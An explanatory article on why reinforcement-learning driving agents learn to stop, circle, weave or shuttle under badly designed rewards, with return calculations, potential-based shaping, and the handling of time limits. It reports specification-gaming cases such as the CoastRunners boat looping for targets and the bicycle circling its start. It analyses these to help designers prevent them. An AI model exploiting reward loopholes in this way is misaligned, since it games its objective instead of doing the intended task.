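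Wasif and colleagues also tested their own system without a reward term that multiplies scores for speed, lane position, heading and stability. The car averaged 19.4 km/h and succeeded on 97 per cent of routes with the complete reward, but it averaged 0.58 km/h and never succeeded without this term. The loss of the speed score explains this better than the loss of a safety check, which should make a car drive recklessly. However, the comparison removed all four scores together, so it can't isolate the effect of speed. Wasif and colleagues take the result as proof of the term's importance as a "safety veto", because a zero on any score makes the whole term zero. The formula also contains a task reward, such as one for progress along the route, but if that reward was active, it was too weak to get the car going.

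One of the earlier methods, ChatScene, adds a small constant to the reward at every step, yet its SAC agents averaged 17.7 km/h in tests and succeeded on 73 per cent of routes. According to *VLM-RL*, the rest of the reward encourages speed and smooth driving. Wasif and colleagues print a different formula, with a constant of 0.1, penalties for acceleration and collisions, and no speed term. Under that formula, a parked car would earn 0.1 at every step, the most any car could earn. Since the agents did drive, the *VLM-RL* description is more likely to match the reward they were trained on. If so, the result shows that a small survival bonus does little harm when movement earns more.

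### When driving scores higher and the car still stops

An agent can end up stationary even when its reward favours driving. In the same CARLA experiment, PPO agents trained with the ASAP-RL reward, which favours progress, overtaking and arrival and penalises collisions, averaged 1.25 km/h in tests. *VLM-RL* suggests that the reward may be too conservative, while Wasif and colleagues describe the resulting driving as aggressive, which is hard to reconcile with an average below walking pace. Parking is unlikely to be optimal under this reward, because a competent driver would collect progress and arrival rewards that a parked car misses. The agents probably got stuck or never learned to drive.

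An appendix to *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* explains how an agent can learn to stop moving. Early in training, an agent acting at random is far more likely to hit the edge of the road than to reach its goal, so almost all its feedback is negative. The critic comes to underestimate the future reward from driving in general. The algorithm then makes the actions that preceded the penalties, including acceleration, less likely. The agent may end up stopped safely on the road, no longer heading for its goal.

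Discounting strengthens the effect because it shrinks the reward for a distant goal more than an early penalty. With 1 point for the goal and a penalty of 0.75, a drive with one collision that still reaches the goal returns 0.25 without discounting, which is better than standing still. At the γ of 0.99 used in training, a collision at step 10 subtracts 0.69 and a goal at step 90 adds 0.41. The same drive then returns −0.28, so standing still scores higher.

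Training can get stuck on standing still even though it is not the best policy, since a clean drive to the same goal still returns 0.41. Freezing is avoidable, as the finished agents reached their goals 99.8 per cent of the time in 10,000 unseen traffic scenes. Only 0.14 per cent neither arrived, collided nor left the road, and any frozen agents would be in that group. The appendix describes freezing as a possibility but gives no count.

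It suggests increasing the entropy coefficient, which sets how strongly training rewards varied actions, to encourage more exploration. Another option is to remove a car when it collides, without a penalty. A failed attempt then returns 0, the same as standing still, so the agent loses nothing by trying. When an attempt succeeds by chance, the algorithm has a positive result to reinforce.

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) explicitly penalize standing still in *SceneFactory*. Their simulator runs many traffic scenes in parallel with detailed vehicle physics, and the reward subtracts 0.05 at every step in which a car moves at less than 1 m/s. They say this is to discourage the policy "from learning to stop and wait". They also say that tuning the reward took extensive iteration, so they may have seen agents do this. But they report no such agents and no training run without the penalty, so the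 paper doesn't show whether agents would stop without it.

The agent earns up to 0.08 per step for keeping to the middle of the lane at any speed, including zero. A car parked there therefore still gains 0.03 per step after the idle penalty. Over a full episode of 1,500 steps, that comes to 45 points, the same as the reward for reaching the goal. Without the penalty, the car would earn 120 points.

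Without discounting, the idle penalty is just large enough to stop a car from waiting outside its goal. If there were no penalty, a car with more than about 19 seconds left would earn more by parking in front of the goal than by collecting the 45 points for reaching it. With the penalty, the remaining lane rewards can never reach 45, because some of the 1,500 steps have already been used. But Zhu and colleagues train with γ = 0.99, which limits the discounted total of even the full 0.08 per step to about 8 points. Progress also earns 2 points per metre, or about 0.67 per step at 10 m/s. The agent therefore has good reason to drive to the goal even without the idle penalty.

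The idle penalty is more likely to be useful early in training. An untrained SceneFactory agent produces throttle and brake values that average zero, and Zhu and colleagues note that such a policy "naturally idles". The agent has to learn that moving is better, even though it loses 6 points for a collision and 20 for touching the edge of the road. The penalty slightly lowers the value of staying still, but it is unknown whether this made any difference. In tests, 500 of 624 agents reached their goals, but the published measures do not separate agents that stood still from others that failed to arrive.

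The penalty also applies to a car that stops for a good reason, such as giving way. At 30 steps a second, the car loses 1.5 points for each second it waits. *Fast Long-Term Multi-Scenario Prediction for Maneuver Planning at Unsignalized Intersections* uses a minimum speed that falls as the distance available for braking shrinks, so a car is not penalized for stopping when the road ahead is blocked.

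## Why would a driving agent drive in circles?

A car can avoid an idle penalty like the one in *SceneFactory* by moving in any direction. Rewards for speed or distance often also count movement that brings the car no closer to its destination. The car can then keep collecting reward until the episode ends, and driving in a circle is the simplest way to do that in a small space.

### What one lap earns

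Suppose the 250-metre route starts beside a large empty car park, where the car can drive in a circle with a 10-metre radius at 6 m/s. One lap is 63 metres long and takes 10.5 seconds. At the 10 m/s of the earlier examples, a turn this tight would use about all the grip tyres have on dry tarmac. The table compares circling at 6 m/s with driving the route at 10 m/s, leaving out the arrival bonus.

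| Progress reward | One lap | Circling for 50 s | Driving the route | Circling overtakes after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w per metre travelled | 63w | 300w | 250w | 42 s |
| w per metre nearer to the destination, nothing for moving away | 20w | about 95w | 250w | about 131 s |
| w per metre nearer, −w per metre farther away | 0 | at most 20w | 250w | never |

Rewarding speed amounts to rewarding each metre travelled. With w = 1 and an arrival bonus of 10, circling until the time limit returns 300 points, while arriving returns 260. A bonus just above 50 would make arriving the better of the two, but the car could still earn more, about 400 points, by driving almost to the destination at 10 m/s and circling there for the remaining 25 seconds.

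Rewarding only the metres that bring the car nearer to its destination is safer on this route. In one half of each lap, the car gets 20 metres closer to a destination outside the circle and earns 20w. In the other half, it moves 20 metres away without losing any reward. A larger circle gives more reward per lap but takes proportionately longer, so at any radius circling earns 1/π, or a little under a third, of what the car would get by driving straight towards its destination at the same speed. At 20w a lap, the car needs 12.5 laps to match the 250w for the route, and the 50-second limit ends the drive long before that. Without a time limit, circling would eventually earn more than completing the route, whatever the values of w and B.

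When the reward also subtracts for moving away, the loss on one half of the lap cancels the gain on the other. The car can gain up to 20w by stopping on the near side of the circle, but further laps don't add to that.

Many rewards mix these types. MetaDrive's default reward, for example, includes a small speed term that would give the circling car 0.27 points a second. Driving the route earns about 271 points, so the car would need to circle for nearly 17 minutes to earn as much. A 50-second time limit makes the flaw harmless here, and so does the rule that ends the episode when the car leaves the road, since few roads are 20 metres wide.

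Discounting makes circling less attractive at the start of a drive than at the end. With γ = 0.99 and 1 point per metre travelled, 50 seconds of circling is worth about 60 points, while driving the route is worth about 93 because the car moves faster and earns its points sooner. But once the car has nearly arrived, finishing is worth little more than the bonus of 10, while circling nearby is worth about 60 if there is no time limit. With the reward for getting nearer, circling is worth roughly 14 to 25 points, depending on where in the lap the car starts, so a bonus of 10 is not reliably enough there either.

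### The bicycle that circled its starting point

In the classic case, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a target 1,000 metres away (*Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*). They used Sarsa(λ), an early algorithm that learns to estimate the return from each action, and counted balancing as learned once the bicycle stayed up for 1,000 seconds.

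In their first experiments, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for riding a bicycle toward the target but did not penalize it for riding away. The bicycle ended up circling its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres, according to a passage reproduced in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Randløv and Alstrøm add that the reward function rewarded this behaviour.

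If the reward was proportional to the distance gained, a lap with a radius of 20 metres earned as much as riding 40 metres straight towards the target, and a lap with a radius of 50 metres earned as much as riding 100 metres. With either radius, the bicycle had to circle for 3.1 kilometres to earn what it would have got for the one-kilometre trip. Riding straight would have earned reward three times as fast, so the reward alone doesn't explain why the agent circled. The highest return would have come from riding to the target and circling just outside it. An agent that circles where it started has probably settled into a local optimum, perhaps because it had learned to stay upright in a steady turn but not yet to hold a course. This is an inference from the arithmetic, since the passage doesn't compare the returns.

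Later accounts have changed the story. *Examples of AI's behaving badly*, a short collection of cautionary cases, describes the bicycle riding in "tiny circles" near its start, though a circle with a 50-metre radius is 100 metres across. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a copy of a widely used list of such cases, places the circles around the goal. But a bicycle circling exactly around its goal would earn nothing under a distance reward, because it would never get any closer.

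### Potential-based shaping

Klassen's slides simplify the bicycle example to a short chain of positions. The agent loses 1 point per step and gains 100 for reaching the goal. To speed up learning, the designer adds a 3-point bonus for each step toward the goal. A step forward now earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so the agent gains a point each time it goes forward and back, and without discounting it can do this forever. If a step back also carries a 3-point penalty, it loses 4 points in total, and going forward and back loses 2 points, as it did before the designer added the bonus.

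Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved the general rule behind this repair, which is the potential-based shaping introduced earlier. If Φ(s) is the potential of state s, the reward added for a step from s to s′ is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Every policy that is best with the added reward is then also best without it, and the other way round. The proof rests on a sum in which almost everything cancels. Over a drive that passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

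[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γⁿΦ(sₙ) − γⁿ⁻¹Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

Only the potentials at the start and end of the drive remain in the total, so the route between them makes no difference, however many loops it contains. If the final state has potential zero, the total is −Φ(s₀) for every drive from the same start. In a task that never ends, the final term approaches zero if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded.

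The same argument applies to individual decisions. In any state s, shaping lowers the expected return of every action by the same amount, Φ(s), so the ranking of the actions does not change. Klassen points out that this holds for any policy the agent might follow afterwards, not only the best one. A policy that is nearly optimal under the shaped reward is therefore also nearly optimal for the task, which is useful because trained driving agents are never exactly optimal.

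Without discounting, the theorem also requires that every policy eventually end the episode. A car that circles forever would violate this condition unless the episode has a time limit that counts as termination.

Suppose the potential is minus the remaining distance in metres, so that it starts at −250 and reaches 0 at the destination. Without discounting, the car earns 1 point for each metre it moves closer and loses 1 for each metre it moves away. The final state must have a potential of zero, so if a crash or the time limit ends the drive early, the potential rises to zero on the last step, which adds the remaining distance to the return. The table assumes a collision penalty of 5 and an arrival bonus of 10.

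| Drive | Task reward only | Progress reward, no final jump | Progress reward with final jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrive | 10 | 260 | 260 |
| Park until the limit | 0 | 0 | 250 |
| Crash halfway | −5 | 120 | 245 |

The 125 points that accompany a crash bring the crashed car's shaping total up to the 250 that every other drive receives, so only the task reward separates the three drives. Without those points, crashing beats parking by 120 points. Leaving out the final jump therefore still prevents circling, but it changes the ranking of other drives.

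A truncation needs no such jump, because shaping already lowers the correct value estimate for the drive's last state by Φ(s), which cancels the leftover term.

Discounted shaping can also mislead a developer who plots undiscounted totals. At γ = 0.99, a car parked at the start receives 250 − 0.99 × 250 = 2.5 points per step, which looks like a large survival bonus. Over unlimited time, those points have a discounted value of 2.5/0.01 = 250, the same as the car would get by driving. But their undiscounted sum over 500 steps is 1,250, so the developer might conclude that the reward favours parking.

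Many driving rewards leave out the γ and subtract the new distance from the old one. If the agent discounts, this is not quite the form in the theorem, because it adds a penalty of 1 − γ per step for each metre still to go. With γ = 0.99, the penalty is 2.5 points per step at 250 metres. Circling is still a poor choice, worth at most about 10 points compared with about 92 for the route. But the added penalty is another living penalty, and it is largest far from the destination, where an agent early in training spends most of its time.

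Ng and colleagues also showed that any shaping reward that cannot be written as a difference of potentials will change the best policy in at least one possible task. Such a reward may still be harmless in a particular task, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) identifies all the changes to a reward that leave a given task's best policies unchanged. For example, a reward per metre travelled fails in a car park but may be harmless on a walled one-way track with a finish line and a short time limit.

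The safe form only helps the agent learn sooner. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that it has the same effect on several basic algorithms as starting the agent with better estimates of the return from each action. Klassen notes that the ideal potential is the best return achievable from each state. That would make learning easy, but the designer doesn't know it, so distance serves as a rough substitute. In one experiment by Ng and colleagues, an agent crosses a grid in which each move succeeds 80 per cent of the time. The potential is minus the estimated number of moves left, which is the distance to the goal divided by 0.8.

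*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared this method with ordinary shaping on a humanoid robot, a complex system, and found that it sped up learning only marginally. However, the method's results depended much less on how heavily the researchers weighted the shaping terms. This would be useful in driving, where designers often tune such weights by trial and error.

Shaping is common in published driving research. Knox and colleagues judged that 13 of the 19 papers they reviewed included it, with rewards for behavior such as passing other vehicles or steering straight. A car can repeatedly collect a reward for overtaking if it loses no reward by dropping back. Knox and colleagues also warn that shaping can speed up training while lowering the best performance that training can reach, and that the designer may notice only the faster training. They recommend defining the shaping reward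 separately from the task reward and reporting both returns.

### A robot in an apartment

Potential-based shaping can't prevent circling if the task reward already favours it. A hobbyist found this out with a small robot that learned to drive around an apartment using a single camera. The robot moved at a fixed speed of about 40 centimetres a second, and an agent trained with soft actor-critic chose the steering angle ten times a second. The reward was zero for driving and negative for collisions, which an accelerometer detected. After each collision the robot automatically backed up and turned around, so training could continue largely unattended.

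The robot first learned to drive in tight circles. Its reward had no progress term. It was essentially the collision-only reward under which the CARLA cars in *VLM-RL* stopped moving, but this robot could not stop because the agent controlled only the steering. Driving in a small circle on a clear patch of floor avoided collisions, as parking would have, and so earned a return of zero, the highest possible. The developer recognized that the behaviour was correct for the reward as written.

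He added a small penalty that grew for as long as the robot wasn't driving straight, and he limited how far the steering angle could change between frames. He also spread each collision penalty over the few frames before the impact, to give the agent more examples of what to avoid. The robot then generally drove straight for longer and learned to steer around some obstacles. It still failed to avoid obstacles it hadn't seen before, and changes in daylight affected it.

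This is one developer's account of one robot, and it doesn't count circles or collisions before and after the change. He could not consistently measure an improvement in how long the robot drove without a collision, because the result depended on where in the apartment it started. Still, the explanation is simple, and the robot was real, which is rare among these cases. The growing penalty for turning would work badly for a road car, because it would also penalise every long bend, and turning round most of all.

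### The car that spun in circles

Writers on AI often mention a self-driving car that was rewarded for speed and learned to spin in circles. The earliest traceable version is a single line, dated 2017, in a list of examples kept by Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind. Mind Matters' *AI, it turns out, can solve any problem* (2018) quotes that line but doesn't name anyone who trained the car or state the reward formula, how long the drives lasted, or whether the car was simulated.

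The later copy in *Specification Gaming Examples* lists authors and original sources for most of its entries, including the bicycle. The entries are in alphabetical order, and there is no entry for a self-driving car between "Running gaits" and "Soccer", where it would appear.

The story is plausible because rewarding speed alone amounts to rewarding distance travelled, so circling earns as much as any other driving at the same speed. If the car also lost points for leaving an open area or hitting its edge, circling would be the safest way to keep moving. But the story is not evidence that driving agents do this, because there is no known experiment behind it.

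Circling is much better documented in a boat racing game. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, in which players score by hitting targets along the course and get nothing directly for finishing. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* describes the boat going around in circles. According to Broadview Press' *Case Study*, it stayed in a lagoon and kept hitting targets that reappeared, and it scored about 20 per cent more than human players although it crashed, caught fire and went the wrong way. DeepMind (2020) treats the targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy. A driving agent could also learn to circle if it were rewarded for reaching waypoints and the code let it collect the same waypoint twice.

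### A reward for speed and turning

A recent reward for a small car-like robot gives circling even more than a reward for distance would. Xiong and Chen (2025), in *Nonholonomic Narrow Dead-End Escape with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated robot to get out of narrow dead ends, which usually takes several forward and reverse moves. At every step of 0.1 seconds, the reward is

|v| + |ω| + v cos θ

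Here v is the speed in metres per second, ω is the turning rate in radians per second, and θ is the angle between the robot's heading and the direction of its goal. The robot earns 500 points for reaching the goal, loses 100 for a minor collision and loses 500 for a crash.

The last term, v cos θ, is the rate at which the robot approaches its goal. It is negative when the robot moves away, so it sums to zero over a closed loop. The other two terms use absolute values, so they never cancel. Xiong and Chen included them to discourage the robot from freezing, but they reward motion in any direction.

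At its top speed of 1 m/s and full steering lock, the robot turns at (1/0.21) × tan 0.645, or about 3.58 radians a second. It drives in a circle with a radius of 28 centimetres, completes a lap in under two seconds and earns an average of 4.58 points per step, compared with 2 for driving straight at the goal. The table compares a full episode of 500 steps spent circling with a straight drive to a goal 8 metres away, the greatest distance used in training.

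| Drive | Return without discounting | Return at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Circle for 500 steps | 2,291 | 455 |
| Drive straight to the goal in 80 steps | 660 | 337 |
| Stand still | 0 | 0 |

Circling scores higher in both columns. At γ = 0.99, which Xiong and Chen used, driving straight to the goal scores higher only if it takes fewer than about 18 steps, meaning the goal is less than 2 metres away.

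The paper describes its penalties as far larger than anything the robot could gain from these terms. This is true of a single step, but a robot circling at full steering lock earns 100 points in 2.2 seconds and 500 in 11 seconds. Over a 50-second episode, the small terms can therefore outweigh every other part of the reward.

Xiong and Chen report no circling, and their robot learned to escape. They made the dead ends harder once the robot was reaching its goal in 60 per cent of training drives, and the finished policy solved more of them than the conventional planners they compared it with. One likely reason for the lack of circling is that the robot needs a clear area about a metre across to drive in a circle, and these dead ends are barely wider than the robot. Discounting also helps, because at γ = 0.99 even endless circling is worth at most 458 points, slightly less than the 500 for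 a goal within immediate reach. The robot can also collect the turning reward by steering from side to side as it advances, so weaving toward the exit may earn more than circling.

The term for turning rate is the main cause of the circling. Without it, a circling robot would earn 1 point per step, or 500 over a full episode. Driving straight to the goal would always earn more, because reaching the goal is worth 500 points and every step toward it adds 2. At γ = 0.99 the gap is wider. Circling would earn about 100 points, and a straight drive would earn at least 200, whatever the distance to the goal.

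## Why would a driving agent weave or shuttle back and forth?

Most roads are too narrow to circle on, but a car can also travel farther by swinging from side to side, which raises the return if the reward counts every metre travelled. Agents also weave when it doesn't raise the return, because many rewards don't penalize steering. A weaving drive then scores about the same as a straight one, so training does little to smooth it out. Some controllers steer jerkily under almost any reward, for example because training adds random noise to their commands or because they can choose only from a few fixed steering angles.

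A developer can tell these causes apart by scoring a straight drive and a weaving one with the same reward. If weaving scores higher, the problem is in the reward formula. If the scores are almost equal, a small steering penalty may stop the weaving. If the straight drive scores clearly higher and the car still weaves, the problem is in the controller or the training. Testing the car without the random noise then shows whether the noise caused the weaving, and a plot of the steering commands shows whether they jump from one limit to the other.

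### What a weaving car earns

Suppose three cars drive the 250-metre route at 10 m/s. The first goes straight. The second weaves one metre to each side of its lane centre, completing a full cycle every 40 metres, so its heading stays within 9 degrees of the road's. The third zigzags across a wide road, always at 20 degrees to it, so it travels 250/cos 20°, or 266 metres. The table leaves out the arrival bonus.

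| Drive | Time | 1 point per metre travelled | 1 point per metre of road | 1 point per metre of road, −0.1 per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 25.0 s | 250 | 250 | 225 |
| Weave within the lane | 25.2 s | 251.5 | 250 | 224.8 |
| Zigzag at 20 degrees | 26.6 s | 266 | 250 | 223.4 |

A reward for speed also rewards sideways movement, unless the designer uses only v cos θ, the part of the speed v that points along the road, where θ is the car's angle to the road. At 20 degrees, this part is 94 per cent of v, so the zigzagging car gets 6 per cent less reward per second than the straight one. It can reach the same total by driving for longer, but with discounting its total stays slightly lower. At γ = 0.99, it gets about 87 points from this reward, compared with 92 for the straight car.

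Under the reward per metre travelled, the zigzagging car gains its 16 points only because it arrives later. All three cars earn the same reward per second, so weaving gains nothing if all episodes last equally long. Discounting at γ = 0.99 cuts the gain to about 1 point. Even without discounting, weaving within a lane gains only 1.5 points, which a slight penalty for straying from the lane centre would outweigh. MetaDrive's small speed term would give the zigzagging car only 0.7 points more than the straight one. An unprojected speed reward is therefore a plausible cause of wide swings but a weak explanation for wobbling within a lane.

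### Crossing the same line again

Shuttling can earn much more than driving the route. Suppose the only reward is 10 points for crossing a waypoint, with one waypoint every 50 metres and the last at the destination. Driving the route earns 50 points in 25 seconds. Suppose also that the code gives the reward again each time the car crosses a waypoint going forward. A car that reaches the first waypoint after 5 seconds, then backs over it and drives forward again every 4 seconds, makes 12 rewarded crossings before the 50-second limit and earns 120 points. If the code also rewards crossings in reverse, the car earns 230. Shuttling still earns more with discounting at γ = 0.99, where forward crossings alone are worth about 18 points and driving the route about 14.

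This example is calculated rather than reported. The closest documented case is the CoastRunners boat, which kept returning to targets that reappeared. Rewarding each waypoint only once per episode stops the car from collecting the same reward repeatedly, and so does subtracting the reward when the car crosses back, as potential-based shaping would.

### The oscillating car in CARLA

Wasif and colleagues report that the agent they call Chen-SAC, one of the earlier methods in their CARLA comparison, "often oscillates in lane-centering". It uses a hand-designed reward. By their formula, the car earns up to 1 point per step for speed in any direction and loses 2 times its distance from the lane centre, 0.5 times its steering angle, and 10 points for a collision. In tests it averaged 21.4 km/h, the highest in the comparison, but its route completion was only 29 per cent and its success rate 8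 per cent.

This reward does not favour weaving, because its other terms more than cancel what a weaving car earns from the unprojected speed term. The in-lane weave in the table has an average offset of 0.64 metres. If the formula measures the offset in metres, this loses the car 1.27 points per step, which is more than it can earn at top speed. A straight drive down the middle of the lane scores far higher, so something other than the reward must cause the weaving.

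Wasif and colleagues blame the difficulty of balancing several hand-tuned terms. The steering penalty may contribute. The formula deducts only 0.05 points for a steering angle of 0.1 radians, so turning back hard is worthwhile for an agent that has drifted off centre, and one that has not yet learned to straighten up in time will overshoot. The penalty also applies to the angle and not to changes in it, so the agent loses no more points for flicking the wheel from left to right than for holding it steady through a bend.

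This explanation is an inference, and the evidence for the oscillation itself is limited. Wasif and colleagues don't say how wide or how frequent the swings were. As with ChatScene, they may have trained the agent with a different formula from the one they print.

### Rewards that ignore steering

The official guide to DeepRacer, a small self-driving model car from Amazon Web Services, includes several sample reward functions. One gives 1 point per step when the car is within a tenth of the track's width of the centre line, and less farther out. Another gives 1 point per step almost anywhere between the borders. Neither takes steering, speed or progress into account, so a car that weaves within the full-reward zone earns as much per step as one that drives straight.

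A third sample, which AWS offers as a way to prevent zigzagging, multiplies the reward by 0.8 whenever the steering angle exceeds 15 degrees. This penalizes a car that alternates between 20 degrees left and 20 degrees right, but not one that alternates between 14 degrees left and 14 degrees right. It also penalizes a car that holds 20 degrees through a tight bend without weaving. The guide tells developers to adjust the threshold to the steering angles available to the car, but gives no measurements of how well the penalty works.

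### Controllers that jump between commands

DeepRacer developers can also restrict the agent to a fixed list of steering and throttle combinations. If the smallest nonzero steering angle on the list is 15 degrees and a bend needs 5, the car has to steer at 15 degrees about a third of the time and go straight in between, whatever reward it is trained with.

A coarse list of actions doesn't have to hurt performance, though. Jaritz, de Charette and colleagues (2018), in *End-to-End Race Driving with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent for a realistic rally game with 32 combinations of steering, throttle and brakes, including nine steering positions. They also tried continuous control, which performed similarly.

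Agents that can choose any command in a range often pick the extremes, a pattern called bang-bang control. Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues explain why with a result from control theory in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* (2021). Let the command a range from −1 to 1, and suppose its effect on the vehicle is proportional to its size. At any moment, the benefit of a command is then some number k times a. The best choice depends on the penalty for the command.

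| Cost of command a | Quantity to maximise | Best command |
|---|---|---|
| None | ka | 1 if k is positive, −1 if k is negative |
| Proportional to size | ka − \|a\| | 1, 0 or −1 |
| Proportional to square | ka − a² | k/2, up to the limits |

A squared penalty on the steering angle makes the command shrink gradually as the benefit of steering shrinks, but a penalty proportional to the angle, like the one in the Chen-SAC formula, can still leave the agent jumping between full lock and straight ahead. The reward is therefore often partly responsible for extreme commands, and in those cases the problem overlaps with that of unpenalized steering.

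Seyde and colleagues tested this on simulated robots and simple machines, not cars. They found that agents forced to use only the extreme commands generally did as well as ordinary agents, across four learning algorithms. The ordinary agents had mostly learned to use extreme commands without being forced to. On a task that penalized large commands, an agent swung a pole upright with extreme commands and then balanced it with commands near zero. But the penalty can also discourage an agent from exploring, so it may never find the behaviour that earns the most reward.

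Some zigzagging disappears with more training. *Initial Training in Mode 2 w/ Control2*, one developer's training log for a car in an emulated racing game, describes an agent with digital steering and a reward for distance along the track. At first it zigzagged and often spun, and later it drove mostly straight. The reward and steering stayed the same, so the most likely cause was too little training, although the log contains no measurements of the zigzagging.

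Random noise is easier to measure. Many algorithms add a fresh random number to every command during training so that the agent tries new actions. Raffin, Kober and Stulp (2020), in *Smooth Exploration for Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, quantify the resulting jerkiness with a continuity cost:

C = 100 × average of ((aₜ₊₁ − aₜ)/Δ)²

Here Δ is the largest possible change in the command. C is 0 for a constant command and 100 for one that jumps between the limits at every step. On four simulated walking and running tasks, fresh noise at every step gave C values from 3.6 to 5.1. A value of 4.8 means that the command typically changes by 22 per cent of its full range per step. Without noise, C was 46 to 61 per cent lower, but the return was 14 to 32 per cent lower on three of the tasks.

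Raffin and colleagues instead make the noise depend on the agent's situation, so that similar situations get similar noise, and redraw it only occasionally. When they redrew it every 64 steps, the continuity cost was 27 to 44 per cent lower than with fresh noise at every step, while the return ranged from 7 per cent lower to 4 per cent higher. They also used the method to train real robots, including a radio-controlled car. On a robot with a tendon-driven neck, they had to stop using ordinary noise early because it was damaging the tendons.

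### The price of smoother steering

A designer can forbid abrupt steering instead of penalizing it. Raffin and Sokolkov (2019), in *Learning to Drive Smoothly in Minutes*, limit how far the steering command can change in one step for a simulated Donkey Car, a small hobby vehicle. They recommend 8,000 training steps (about 5 to 10 minutes) for a limit of 0.15, and 20,000 steps (about 20 minutes) for a limit of 0.1, which is meant for very smooth driving. The recommended number of steps is thus two and a half times as high for the smoother setting, though these are suggested settings and not a controlled comparison.

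Vasco, Seno and colleagues (2024), in *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo*, combine a limit with two penalties. Their agent can change its steering angle by at most 3 degrees every tenth of a second. It loses reward in proportion to each change, and it loses more when two large changes in a row go in opposite directions. The extra penalty targets weaving most directly, because a car that turns smoothly into a bend doesn't trigger it. (As printed, the formula requires both changes to exceed a threshold with their signs included, which two opposite changes can't do if the threshold is positive. Presumably the code compares their sizes.)

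The agent raced on three tracks, each with lap times from more than 130,000 human players, and beat the fastest of them in at least 94 per cent of its laps. An agent can therefore steer smoothly and still drive very fast. In the main ablations, Vasco and colleagues removed parts of the training architecture and the inputs one at a time, so the results don't show how much the steering penalties contributed. In *Learning from Simulation, Racing in Reality* (2020), an agent for a miniature race car with smoothed commands outperformed plain soft actor-critic, which suggests that smoothing can even help, although the agent's training method also differed.

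*Self driving algorithm for an active four wheel drive racecar* (2025) reports that penalising commands outside the permitted range stabilised training, but the penalty is meant to keep commands within the limits, not to stop the agent from switching back and forth between them.

### Staying in the middle of the road

A penalty for leaving the centre of the road also makes weaving expensive, but it can hold a racing car to a slow line. Jaritz and colleagues compared four rewards, where v is the car's speed, α its angle to the road, d its distance from the middle and r the road's width:

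| Reward | Formula |
|---|---|
| Speed along the road, from earlier work | v cos α |
| With a distance penalty | v(cos α − d) |
| With a penalty only beyond the road's edge | v(cos α − max(d − r/2, 0)) |
| With a penalty that rises smoothly near the edge | v(cos α − 1/(1 + e^(−4(\|d\| − r/2)))) |

The plain speed reward barely discourages a small weave, because the cosine of a small angle is close to 1. The in-lane weave from the earlier table loses only 0.6 per cent of this reward. With the distance penalty, the same weave loses about 64 per cent if d is in metres.

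On one track, the agent with the plain speed reward averaged 106.3 km/h and hit something 9.2 times per kilometre. Adding the distance penalty cut hits by 75 per cent, to 2.3 per kilometre, and average speed by 14 per cent, to 91.4 km/h, even though none of the four rewards penalised collisions directly. Jaritz and colleagues describe the faster agent's style as "much rougher", but they don't measure its steering, and many of its hits may have come from sliding along the guard rail rather than weaving.

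Jaritz and colleagues trained their main agent with the distance penalty, and it didn't take bends on the inside as a racing driver would. They attribute this to a lack of anticipation and to the car always trying to stay in the middle. The penalty alone would be enough to discourage the racing line. With d in metres, a car more than a metre off centre earns a negative reward, which grows larger with speed. The two rewards that leave most of the road's width free might have allowed a better line, but the paper gives no speeds for them.

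The racing line lets a car corner faster because a wider curve allows more speed for the same grip. For example, a right-angled bend might have a centre line with a radius of 50 metres and room for the car to move 3 metres to either side. If the car starts on the outside, touches the inside halfway round and finishes on the outside, it can follow a curve with a radius of about 67 metres and go about 16 per cent faster than along the centre line.

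The agent in *Super-Human Performance in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), whose reward measured progress along the course, learned to use the whole width of the track. It closely matched the speed of the fastest human driver and sometimes exceeded it. The game and the training differed from those of Jaritz and colleagues, so the reward may not explain all of the difference between the two agents.

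A designer can also keep the penalty and change the line the car is meant to follow. Evans, Engelbrecht and Jordaan (2021), in *Reward Signal Design for Autonomous Racing*, compared several rewards in a simulation of small F1/10th race cars. The agents that drove the fastest laps were trained with a reward based on the car's distance and speed relative to the path with the least curvature. Such an agent still loses reward for weaving, but its reference line already straightens the bends.

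## How do time limits and rules against standing still change what is learned?

Designers often add a time limit, or a rule that ends the episode when the car stands still, just to save simulator time. Either rule can change which policy collects the most reward, because a car that parks, circles or drives back and forth collects reward only until the episode ends. The effect depends largely on how the learning code treats the last step.

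### The last update of an episode

The critic's target is r + γV(s′), the reward just received plus the discounted estimate of the new state's value. The program drops γV(s′) after a termination and keeps it after a truncation, so the value it learns for a parked car depends on whether it treats the time limit as a termination or a truncation.

Suppose a parked car loses 0.1 points per step and the limit is 500 steps. With truncation and γ = 0.99, the critic settles on −10, the value of losing 0.1 per step forever. With termination, 499 updates in 500 have the target −0.1 + 0.99V, and one has the target −0.1. If the agent can't see a clock, all 500 steps look the same to it, so the critic averages them:

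V = −0.1 + 0.99 × (499/500) × V

This gives about −8.3. According to Pardo and colleagues, an agent that stays in one place perceives a 1/T chance of the episode ending at each step, where T is the time limit.

| Treatment of the limit | Value of parking, γ = 0.99 | Value of parking, γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | −10 | −100 |
| Termination, no clock | −8.3 | −33 |
| Termination, clock visible, 500 steps left | −9.9 | −39 |
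| Termination, clock visible, 10 steps left | −1.0 | −1.0 |

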